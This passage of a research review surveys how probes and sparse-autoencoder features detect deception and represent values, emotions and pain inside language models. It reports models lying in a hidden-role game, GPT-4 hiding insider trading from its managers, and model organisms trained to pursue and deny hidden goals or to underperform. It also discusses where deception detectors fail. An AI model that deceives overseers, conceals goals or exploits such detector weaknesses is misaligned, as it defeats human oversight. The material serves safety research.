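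To flag deceptive replies with a probe, researchers also have to pick a threshold. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reproduced the probe on Llama 3.3 70B. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of 1,000 control samples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and replies. At that threshold, it flagged 86.7% of the deceptive replies, matching the original result.

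A 1% false alarm rate is still high if lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 replies, the probe would catch about 87 of the 100 deceptive ones and flag about 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. The threshold was also set using honest replies to Alpaca's everyday instructions, few of which concern deceit, so the 1% rate doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest discussion of fraud.

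According to Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

In *AgentDecept* (2026), a later study of tool-using agents, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. But it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs when false alarms were limited to 1% of neutral turns, and 56.8% when the limit was 2%. Google's Gemini wrote the transcripts, and the researchers recorded the activations of a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read them. A detector can evidently work well on a model that is only reading about another model's deception, so good detection on replayed text isn't evidence that a probe responds to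 a model's own conduct.

### Labeled features during a game of lying

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) tested SAE features that already had labels such as "deception", rather than probes built from examples that researchers choose. The test adapts Secret Hitler, a party game with hidden teams, into a written transcript that a model joins in the sixth round. The model plays the Fascist Leader, who wins at once if elected president. Two players demand to know which side it is on. A law of the game forbids lying in speeches, but nobody enforces it and the new president can pardon offenders. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

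All 38 models lied at least once. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model, too few to compare most models' rates, though Grok 3 stood out by lying in only 2 of 10. The lying didn't depend on the political theme. All six models tested with teams named Snails and Slugs lied at least once, and models also lied with team names such as Day and Night.

Another version had teams called Truthers and Liars. Qwen2.5-72B, the secret leader of the Truthers, told the other players "I am a Liar" and promised to lead with integrity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted that it was aligned with the Liars. Both statements mention lying and make nearly the same claim, but only Qwen2.5-72B's is a lie.

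The team used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, to see which features were active during the lies. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably. The results were similar for some transcripts from an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its insider trading from its managers.

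DeLeeuw and colleagues then tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with a dashboard from Goodfire, an interpretability company. The dashboard let users set a feature anywhere from −1 (full suppression) to +1 (its maximum). The team adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, concealment, identity and similar themes while the model played the leader of the Slugs, but it kept claiming to be a Snail. Setting a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme did not change whether the model lied, although steering sometimes changed the wording of a lie. By comparison, adjusting features about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

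There were three exceptions:

- Fully suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the text became much less coherent.
- Raising a feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read more like public apologies than game speeches.
- Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts that otherwise got an honest answer.

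The second exception is awkward for anyone who searches for features by label, because nothing in that label suggests honesty.

The paper's subtitle says that current safety tools "are blind", which is a stronger claim than these results support. The team found its features by searching automated labels, which tend to describe what a text mentions and leave out what it does. A search for "deception" would therefore mostly return features about the subject. Features that respond to lies, or help cause them, could have labels about elections or self-presentation. The failure of single features also doesn't show that none of them contributed, since several could produce the behavior together. The occasional success with three at once hints at this, although the damage to coherence makes it hard to interpret.

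The game also involves an unusual kind of deception. Its prompt begins by telling the model to play "ruthlessly to win", and players of such games expect one another to bluff, so a feature for wrongful deceit might not activate. DeLeeuw and colleagues concede that the instruction rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception. They also concede that the features for lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them disrupts both the lying and the play.

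In their one reported success for SAEs, they gave Llama models 149 insider-trading prompts and compared average feature activity, without using labels to choose the features. The activity clearly separated cases in which the model made the trade from cases in which it refused. But a detector of trade orders would produce the same separation, and the features that best distinguished the two groups had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns".

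*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives better evidence that SAEs retain information about deception. Classifiers that used SAE features from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model detected deception about as well as, or slightly worse than, classifiers that used the original activations. If that holds for the dictionaries in the game experiment, the labels caused more of the problem than the dictionaries did.

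Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, selected features for their effects and found labeled ones that did control concealment. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer computes. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a secret word and told it to keep the word hidden. They counted a reply as deceptive if it didn't reveal the word when a user asked. Each of the 112 features they listed reversed the outcome on at least one prompt when steered. Suppressing the ten most common features made the model reveal the word every time. Suppressing only the two labeled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" also made it reveal the word every time, while suppressing other pairs did so 45.8% of the time on average.

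Raising the ten features was less reliable. It made the model conceal the word in 21% of the cases where it had been open, and reveal it in half of the cases where it had concealed it. More importantly, a model that keeps a password private because it has been told to isn't lying. Lim and colleagues found features that drive confidentiality, so their results don't contradict the finding that features labeled "deception" failed to stop a lie.

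### Deceptive-looking text without the intent

Probes can be tested more directly by keeping the text that accompanies deception and removing the attempt to deceive. Gupta and colleagues did this with two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes, the one trained on paired instructions and another trained on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. The model wasn't trying to fool anyone in any of the test replies, so every reply that a probe flagged was a false positive.

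| Test | What the model does | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Completes a fact with obvious irony | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | Gives absurd answers as part of an agreed game | 87–100% |
| Recital | Speaks a liar's line as an actor in rehearsal | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | States what a 14th-century farmer would believe | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
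| Alien | Describes the world as a newcomer to Earth | Below 36% |
| Translation | Translates a liar's reply into Spanish | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | Rewords a liar's reply | Below 36% |

In the recital test, for example, the model plays a student in a drama and recites the excuse "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes detect role-playing, incorrect information or text related to deception, and don't distinguish lying from reciting lines in a play.

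The last two rows of the table suggest that topic isn't the whole explanation. The translation prompt is about deception, since it describes an employee who pretends to be sick to get a day off. A probe that detected only topic should have fired on it as often as on the recital. One difference is that the actor says the false thing in the first person, while the translator relays someone else's words. The probes may respond to the model making a false statement in its own voice, whether or not the statement could deceive anyone. The low rate for the alien could be because at least some of its replies were true, such as one saying that Russia is the largest country.

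von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried eight earlier probes on models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first version of the test, the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. Most of the probes did well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could do this just by noticing which instructions came first. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character. The AUROC of the Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438, slightly worse than chance. Their role-play probe held up better, falling from 0.941 to 0.819.

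To find out what the probes were responding to, von Klinski and colleagues wrote questions on which truth and obedience conflict. One asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it. Every earlier probe except one scored below chance, meaning it tended to rate the correct but disobedient answer as less truthful. The Goldowsky-Dill instruction probe, for example, scored 0.170. The exception was a probe whose scores were inverted on other tests. Some of what these probes detected as deception was therefore failure to follow an instruction.

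The researchers then trained a linear probe on data that included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared character instruction and 1.000 on the test of obedience. The 1.000 was expected, because they had designed the training data to break that link, but the 0.976 shows that the fix also worked on a different kind of test. They expect other confounding factors remain.

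These two sets of stress tests use different standards for a good detector. Gupta and colleagues count an alarm on the medieval peasant as a mistake, because the model is openly playing a part. Von Klinski and colleagues count an alarm on the medieval physician as a success, because the reply contradicts what the assistant would normally say and could mislead a reader. A probe that passed one test perfectly would have to fail comparable cases in the other. Researchers who disagree about whether deception probes work are therefore partly disagreeing about whether the probes should detect falsehood or the attempt to deceive.

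### Evidence that probes detect more than the topic

Natarajan and colleagues argue that instruction probes capture intent. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance each choice explained:

| What varied | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| The honest and deceptive instructions | 70.6% |
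| Layer | 2.7% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% |
| Choice of tokens | 0.6% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. The researchers reason that different instructions evoke different deceptive intentions, while different facts change only the content.

This calculation supports that conclusion only weakly. Both halves of every training pair contain the same facts, so the facts can't help a probe tell the halves apart, and changing them was unlikely to matter much. Only the instructions differ. Changing them changes both the intention the model is supposed to adopt and the words about deception that it reads, so a probe that responded only to those words would be just as sensitive to the choice of instructions.

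Other results from the same study are harder to explain by topic. The researchers wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, forgery and the white lie, and seven control pairs for harmless behavior such as joking, role-play and not knowing. The control probes' scores formed a separate cluster. On artificial test sets for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8, so the probes were partly detecting something the kinds have in common.

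Matching mattered most on a test that pressures models to deny facts they have learned. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, compared with 0.697 for a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe classifies truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This fits the evidence that such probes partly track disobedience.

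The strongest evidence that deception detectors respond to more than the subject of deception comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the conversation. Many of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes or no answer that may be true or false. Their most elaborate probe is a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once.

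This probe was tested on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Each had a hidden goal that it habitually denied. In one comparison, two organisms denied having the same goal, but only one of them was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and subject, yet the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

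The two organisms have different weights, so in principle the probe might have detected some other trace of their training. A further experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues addresses this with a single model, trained to steer enterprise customers toward Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. A line in its instructions identified the customer's type. When the model denied the goal to enterprise customers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials at a 2% false alarm rate. When it denied the same goal to free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. The weights were the same in both cases, and the line about the customer's subscription didn't mention deception.

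The probe's results were weaker for some organisms. For each of eight organisms, the researchers compared denials of a goal the model had with denials of goals it didn't have. AUROCs were above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for one that was supposed to underperform at mathematics. The researchers offer evidence that this model may not represent itself as having the goal until it sees an example of the behavior. A much simpler method worked about as well. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and to denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

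Hollinsworth and colleagues aim to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They don't claim to detect intent, and their definition excludes replies that mislead with carefully chosen truths. They also warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. Within those limits, their experiments show that a probe can respond to whether a model's own statement is a lie when the subject stays the same. The experiments don't show that older probes, trained on narrower data, do so.

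All of these probes depend on a mismatch between what a model says and what it represents as true or proper. They can therefore miss a model that treats its harmful conduct as right, as Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*.

### Detecting deception and controlling it

Most of the training data for these probes came from models that researchers had instructed to deceive, or from text that researchers had written for the models. The lies that matter in practice are spontaneous. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt gave the model a fact and a question about it. In the instructed setting, the prompt also told the model to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous setting, it instead gave the model an incentive to deceive, and a judge model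 then classified the reply as honest, a fabrication or an omission.

Luikham computed one direction for spontaneous deception and one for instructed deception, each time subtracting the average activation on honest replies from the average on deceptive ones. The cosine between the two directions (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular) was 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.011 for two random directions. Spontaneous and instructed deception therefore overlap considerably in this model, but not completely.

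Probes transferred better in one direction than in the other:

| Training setting | Test setting | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on honest replies and the accuracy on deceptive replies, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes that also had to classify the type of deception did much worse when transferred from instructed to spontaneous lies, recognizing only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions. A probe could get the perfect score in the first row just by detecting the instruction to deceive, because that instruction accompanies every deceptive example.

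In steering, by contrast, instructed directions usually had the larger effect, although the spontaneous direction was slightly better at both increasing and reducing spontaneous omissions. Adding the instructed fabrication direction to spontaneous prompts raised the judge's average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 45.9. Luikham also tried to suppress the few spontaneous fabrications that occurred without steering. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of them honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction. Random directions made 35% honest, so many of these fabrications were easy to disrupt.

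The best token positions for detection and steering also differed. Probes worked best on the tokens of the reply. At the last token of the prompt, a probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.530, barely better than guessing, yet directions taken from that position were the most effective for steering. The study is limited to one model and relies on a judge that agreed with a human rater on 85% of fabrication ratings and 82% of omission ratings.

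In a more recent experiment, *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found that activations recorded before an agent made its decision contained information about whether it would later deceive. When the researchers steered agents that a detector had flagged, honest outcomes rose above their 50% starting point and peaked at a moderate steering strength. Stronger steering reduced dishonesty further but produced more invalid results. The researchers describe their signals as predictors of behavior, not direct evidence of intent, because they labeled their examples by what the agents did.

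### Four sets of text

The trouble with many of these experiments is that the deceptive examples differ from the honest ones in subject as well as conduct. The remedy is to vary the two separately, which takes four sets of text. Suppose a coding model has a log that shows whether it ran the tests a user asked for:

| | No mention of deception | Mention of deception |
|---|---|---|
| **The log shows that the model ran the tests** | Neither: "I ran all the tests." | Mention only: "I wouldn't lie to you. I ran all the tests." |
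| **The log shows that the model ran no tests** | Enactment only: "I ran all the tests." | Both: "I wouldn't lie to you. I ran all the tests." |

The replies in each column are identical, so only the log determines which are lies. Let $a_0$ be the feature's average activity when there is neither mention nor enactment, $a_M$ its activity with mention only, $a_E$ with enactment only, and $a_{ME}$ with both. The average effects of mention and enactment are then

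$$\text{mention} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_M - a_0) + (a_{ME} - a_E)\big]$$

$$\text{enactment} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_E - a_0) + (a_{ME} - a_M)\big]$$

The two effects add up to $a_{ME} - a_0$. Researchers measure only this sum if they compare lies told in conversations about deception with honest replies to everyday questions. Suppose the four averages are 0.2, 2.0, 0.4 and 2.2, in the order above. The simple comparison gives a difference of 2.0, so the feature looks like an excellent lie detector. In the full design, mention accounts for 1.8 of that difference and enactment for 0.2.

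To test for the word-producing and behavior-driving roles, researchers also raise or remove the feature while the model answers the same prompts again, and count both false reports and words about deception. For a feature labeled "deception", the predictions are:

| Role | Activity across the four sets | Effect of changing the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mention-detecting | High in both sets that mention deception, low in the others | No prediction |
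| Enactment-detecting | High in both sets where the model lies, low in the others | No prediction |
| Word-producing | No prediction | Raising it adds talk of lies and honesty, but the share of false reports stays the same |
| Behavior-driving | No prediction | Raising it makes false reports more common or removing it makes them rarer, even if the vocabulary stays the same |

A feature that is high in every set except the one with neither mention nor enactment detects both.

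The stress tests suggest adding two controls to the design. False statements that deceive nobody, such as an actor's lines or an honest mistake, would show whether an apparent enactment detector is instead detecting falsehood. Truthful replies that break an instruction would show whether it is detecting disobedience. Researchers should also set any alarm threshold using honest text that mentions deception as well as everyday requests.

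The model has to produce the lies itself. If researchers write the lies and insert them into the conversation, they may be measuring how the model reads a lie, as in the replayed transcripts of *AgentDecept*. They also can't order the model to lie, because the order mentions deception. A better way is to give the model an incentive to lie, sample many replies to the same prompt and sort them by whether they are true. Hollinsworth and colleagues did something similar with multiple-choice questions. They first checked which answer a model consistently gave, then added a hint that favored a different one. They sampled replies to each prompt until they had both an honest answer and a deceptive one, up to a limit of 16 replies.

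## Does a model represent its own values and other people's in the same way?

The four sets of text at the end of the previous section vary whether a conversation mentions deception and whether the model deceives, but they leave out everyone else. A user may be planning a fraud, or a character in a story may be keeping a promise despite great hardship, and the model has to write sensibly about both. If the model uses a single direction for the user, the character and itself, we can tell from that direction's activity that honesty or deceit matters at that point in the text, but not whose it is.

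The way models are trained gives some reason to expect that they use the same representations for their own values and other people's. Pretraining text is by and about many people, and a model can predict that text better if it represents what each person wants. Alignment training then mostly teaches the model to write as one character, the assistant, and reusing the existing representations for the assistant's values may be easier than learning new ones.

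### Values by default and values on request

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same internal components to express a value by default as it does when prompted to express it. They used the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as benevolence and achievement, on opposite sides.

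The team gathered 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations that bore on these values and had models answer them under two conditions. The default condition had no system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). In the prompted condition, the system prompt assigned the model a value, for example by telling it that it values stimulation and explaining what that means. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value. To get a value vector, the team averaged the activations over each whole reply, then subtracted one group's average from the other's, as Luikham did for deception.

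This gives a default vector $v_D$ and a prompted vector $v_P$ for each value. To isolate what is special to the default vector, Han and colleagues subtracted the part of it that lies along the prompted one:

$$v_{D\,\text{only}} = v_D - \frac{v_D \cdot v_P}{v_P \cdot v_P}\, v_P$$

Swapping the two vectors gives the part specific to prompting. The team also looked for value neurons, whose output weights lie mostly in the plane spanned by $v_D$ and $v_P$. They classed a neuron as shared, default-only or prompted-only if its output weights pointed within 30 degrees of the corresponding axis.

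The two mechanisms overlap. At every layer, the default and prompted vectors for a value had a positive cosine similarity, and some neurons were part of both mechanisms. Amplifying these shared neurons often raised expression of a value more than amplifying neurons unique to one mechanism. The arrangement of the ten shared directions also resembled Schwartz's circle, while that of the directions that distinguish default from prompted expression did not. Han and colleagues conclude that the shared part represents the meaning of each value.

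To compare their effects, the team added each vector to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it answered Schwartz's own questionnaire. The model either chose from six fixed answers or replied freely, with GPT-4o scoring the free replies from 0 to 10. These are the average increases over ten values and five languages:

| Vector added | Fixed answers | Free replies |
|---|---|---|
| Default | +1.74 | +0.98 |
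| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Default-only part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted-only part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

When the model chooses from fixed answers, the prompted-only part keeps almost three quarters of its vector's effect and the default-only part keeps about a quarter. Han and colleagues infer that prompting adds something that makes a value easier to steer. But in free replies, each unique part keeps about half of its vector's effect, and the two full vectors have nearly equal effects. The asymmetry may therefore depend largely on the task of picking an option on a scale.

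The clearer difference is in vocabulary. When steered toward achievement on a set of written dilemmas, the model often used "work", "project" and "high" with the default vector, and "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted one. With the default-only part, 40% of the two-word sequences in the replies were distinct, compared with 20% for the prompted-only part. According to automated descriptions, default-only neurons for achievement responded to situations such as overcoming a setback, even where the text didn't name the value, while prompted-only neurons mostly responded to definitions and keywords. The prompted-only components look more like features that detect mentions of a value and produce words for it, and the default-only ones respond more to situations in which the value is at stake.

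Prompted vectors also contain a component shared across values. The difference $v_P - v_D$ was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.476 between pairs. Adding the average difference made models follow system prompts more closely, including unsafe ones they would normally resist. Deception probes trained on instructions had a similar problem, since they partly tracked obedience. A "benevolence" direction built by telling a model to be benevolent will also capture some general tendency to follow prompts.

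Han and colleagues call the values expressed in the default condition "intrinsic" and take them to reflect the model's inherent values, but the user's message can also affect which values a reply expresses. If someone asks how to win a promotion, a helpful answer will express achievement because the user cares about it. The sorting step records that the reply expresses the value, but not whether the model supplied it or is serving the user's. The experiment separates values that a system prompt assigns from values that arise without one, but it doesn't separate the model's values from the user's.

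### Playing a character with other preferences

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had a model play whole characters, including an evil one, rather than just assigning it a value. They had Gemma-3-27B, another open Google model, choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and gave each task a score, or utility, that best explained the choices. They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from activations, using only the choices the model made as its ordinary assistant.

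The evil character provides a test of whether the probe learned only the assistant's tastes, because the character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. Gilg and colleagues applied the probe to activations recorded while the model played that character, and the probe's predictions correlated with the character's own utilities at +0.243. This correlation is weak, but a probe that had learned only the assistant's tastes should have produced a negative one.

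A second test held the text fixed. The researchers took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and wrote a reply fulfilling each request. When the model played the assistant, the probe scored the harmful exchanges 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When it played the evil character, the probe scored the harmful exchanges 1.15 points higher. A probe on a separate text-encoding model that read the same conversations scored the harmful ones lower in both cases. So the direction seems to represent what the current character favors. High activity on a harmful task would show that the character the model is playing likes the task, and a researcher would need to know which character that is.

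Steering supports this interpretation in Gemma, where the same direction shifted the choices of every character tested. In a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the team found almost no transfer between the assistant and a sadistic character they had created by further training instead of a prompt. Sharing may be limited to roles the model takes on for one conversation. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that smaller models may compress several characters' preferences into a common space, while larger ones keep them separate.

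### Discussing a value and deciding by it

Even with only one speaker, a value can appear in a text as a topic or as a reason for a choice. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same direction represents a value in both roles. They studied ten values they selected themselves, including patriotism, equality, integrity, curiosity and courage, in six open models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters.

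For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated ones. A language model explained each sentence in under 80 words, and GPT-4o rated every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations. The training data therefore consist entirely of discussion, and many of the explanations name the value, since GPT-4o had to name it in each of the 400 sentences about it.

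The researchers applied the probes to held-out explanations, descriptions of concrete events, and reasoning about decisions. In all six models, the probe for a value scored texts about that value higher than texts about other values, for all three kinds of text. The event descriptions are the most informative test, because a story can involve curiosity without using the word. One of the paper's examples is about children who spend hours deciphering a diary they found in an attic.

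The result for decisions is weaker than it sounds. To get reasoning they could measure, the researchers gave the model a story and asked it to analyze the content "only from the perspective of human-value", so the model's reply was a discussion of values. The probe's success shows that it transfers from one kind of discussion to another, but not whether it would respond while a model was making a choice without mentioning values.

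Zhang and colleagues also tested whether steering changes the model's decisions and its judgments about texts. They added or subtracted each probe's direction while the model read a text, then asked it a question. For explanations and events, they asked whether the text was related to the value. For decisions, they gave the model a dilemma with two options, one of which reflected the value, and asked what it would do. Steering moved both the model's choices and its answers about events in the expected direction. It left the answers about abstract explanations unchanged on average, and the paper suggests that abstract values may act as "stable anchors".

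The null result has a simpler explanation. For the event and decision tests, the researchers had removed texts on which the model was already nearly certain, and they did not do this for the explanations. Suppose steering adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of answering yes, so that a probability $p$ becomes

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta\right)}}$$

With $\delta = 1$, an undecided answer moves from 0.50 to 0.73. If half the texts start at 0.99 and half at 0.01, the same shift moves them to 0.996 and 0.027, and their average goes from 0.50 to 0.51. The same intervention would then appear to have a large effect on events and almost none on explanations, even with no difference in how the model stores abstract values. Zhang and colleagues report that answers about explanations were highly polarized, and they also hypothesize that such texts lie where steering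 has no visible effect.

The questions about events also measure something closer to the mention of a value than to approval. In one story, a scientist's work is "sustained not by courage" but by ego. When the researchers raised the courage direction, Qwen3-8B changed its answer to say the story was related to courage, because the text brings the value up. In another, a critic praises a mediocre book to protect future access to new releases. When the researchers raised the integrity direction, the model said this story was related to integrity, on the grounds that the critic had compromised it.

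The choices are better evidence of an effect on decisions. When asked how it would handle a tense political conversation with a foreign friend, Llama3-8B chose to discuss both perspectives. After researchers increased activity along the patriotism direction, it chose to change the subject and emphasize its nation's good points. A direction learned from discussions of patriotism can therefore influence at least a hypothetical choice. This means researchers can't tell from high activity along such a direction whether the model is discussing the value or using it to decide. To separate the two, they need choices that the model makes without being asked about values, and matching discussions in which it has nothing to decide.

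### Emotion vectors follow the text

None of these studies followed a value direction token by token to see whose value it represented. The closest work concerns emotions. Emotions differ from values in that they can be much briefer, but researchers can extract directions for both in much the same way.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The team averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged over all the stories for that emotion. They then subtracted the mean across emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation found in emotionally neutral transcripts, to reduce the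 influence of unrelated properties of the text.

Although the vectors come from fictional characters, they also activated on users' messages that implied an emotion without naming it, such as one from a person with an eviction notice and no savings. Steering with them changed the assistant's stated preferences and behavior. The vectors are also arranged by pleasantness and intensity, much as psychologists arrange human emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might give the same layout. The same caution applies to the circle of values that Han and colleagues recovered, because a model could learn it from the way people write about values without holding any of them.

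To find out whose emotion the vectors track, the team wrote eight messages in which the user expresses a feeling that a good assistant would not share in its reply. In one, a user cheerfully reports putting all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. The team read the vectors at the punctuation ending the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The two sets of readings were barely correlated (0.11). The "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

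The model then wrote 20 tokens of each reply. The average reading over the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings at the colon and at 0.59 with readings at the end of the user's message. Squared, these correlations account for about 76% and 35% of the variation. The sample is small, and the colon has an advantage because it comes immediately before the reply. Still, moving the measurement by a few tokens changed what it mostly reflected, from the feeling in the message to the tone of the coming answer.

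Emotion vectors on the user's tokens also seem to reflect more than the user's feelings. In another test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in later layers while the model was still processing the message. The user isn't terrified, so the vector seems to reflect the danger of the situation.

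Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the current phrase and the text about to follow. They found no sign that the vectors encode a lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. The model can still track how a character feels over a long conversation, because at each token it can attend to what it computed earlier. But averaging the "desperate" vector's activation over a conversation would measure how much desperation was relevant to someone, whether or not that was the assistant.

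The value vectors from Han and colleagues can't show whether a value is active throughout a reply or only in a few phrases, because they come from averages over whole replies. One might hope for steady activity, since values are supposed to be stable.

### The pain direction

One direction does appear to separate the model from the user. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a representation of pain in 25 open models. They used 200 sentences, half of which described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The rest were controls, such as sentences describing fear without harm. They ended each sentence with "I feel:", subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for pain, and removed from the result the directions along which the controls varied most.

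They then read this direction in 420 short conversations, at the token where the model was about to reply. The scores are in standard deviations from the average conversation:

| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm aimed at the model, such as insults or gaslighting | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| A user who is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral requests and chat | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

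A user's broken arm or kidney stone produced the lowest pain score of any category, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues extracted fear and negative emotion in a similar way, and both scored higher for the suffering user than for harm to the model.

The two kinds of conversation differ in content as well as target, since one is full of hostility and the other of grief and illness. To separate the two effects, the researchers rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that users aimed nearly the same words at themselves. This lowered the pain score by 0.39 to 0.51, about half of the original gap between the hostile and neutral conversations. So the target matters, and the wording probably explains some of the rest.

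Tagliabue and colleagues tested whether the direction concerns the model itself by swapping the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to answer. Harm to the one about to answer still scored +0.46, and the other speaker's suffering scored −0.52. The gap also remained under all nine identities they gave the model, including Marie Curie and a talking teapot. It shrank to about a fifth when the conversation became dialogue between characters in a user's novel, though that framing weakened other differences too. These results fit a direction for harm to whoever speaks next. In an ordinary chat that is the assistant, so the two interpretations predict the same readings. The researchers consider the tests exploratory, partly because they can't tell whether the models fully took on the identities.

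The contrast also depends on the layer. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) aimed the same 20 insults and threats at the assistant, a coworker and the user in turn. At the late layers where researchers had extracted the direction, harm to the coworker or the user scored higher than harm to the assistant in all three models tested. When Ferrara rebuilt the direction at every layer, harm to the assistant clearly scored highest in 15 of 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, most of them early, but in only 6 of 28 and 3 of 32 layers of two smaller models. The direction still carries information about whose pain it is, since sentences describing pain in the first person moved it about twice as far as matched third-person sentences.

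Asking the model may not settle the matter, because its answers can leave out information that is present inside it. Ferrara injected the pain direction into Qwen2.5-32B and asked what had changed, and none of the answers in 2,880 trials named pain. A probe could tell injected pain from injected sadness almost perfectly at the same point, so the information was there.

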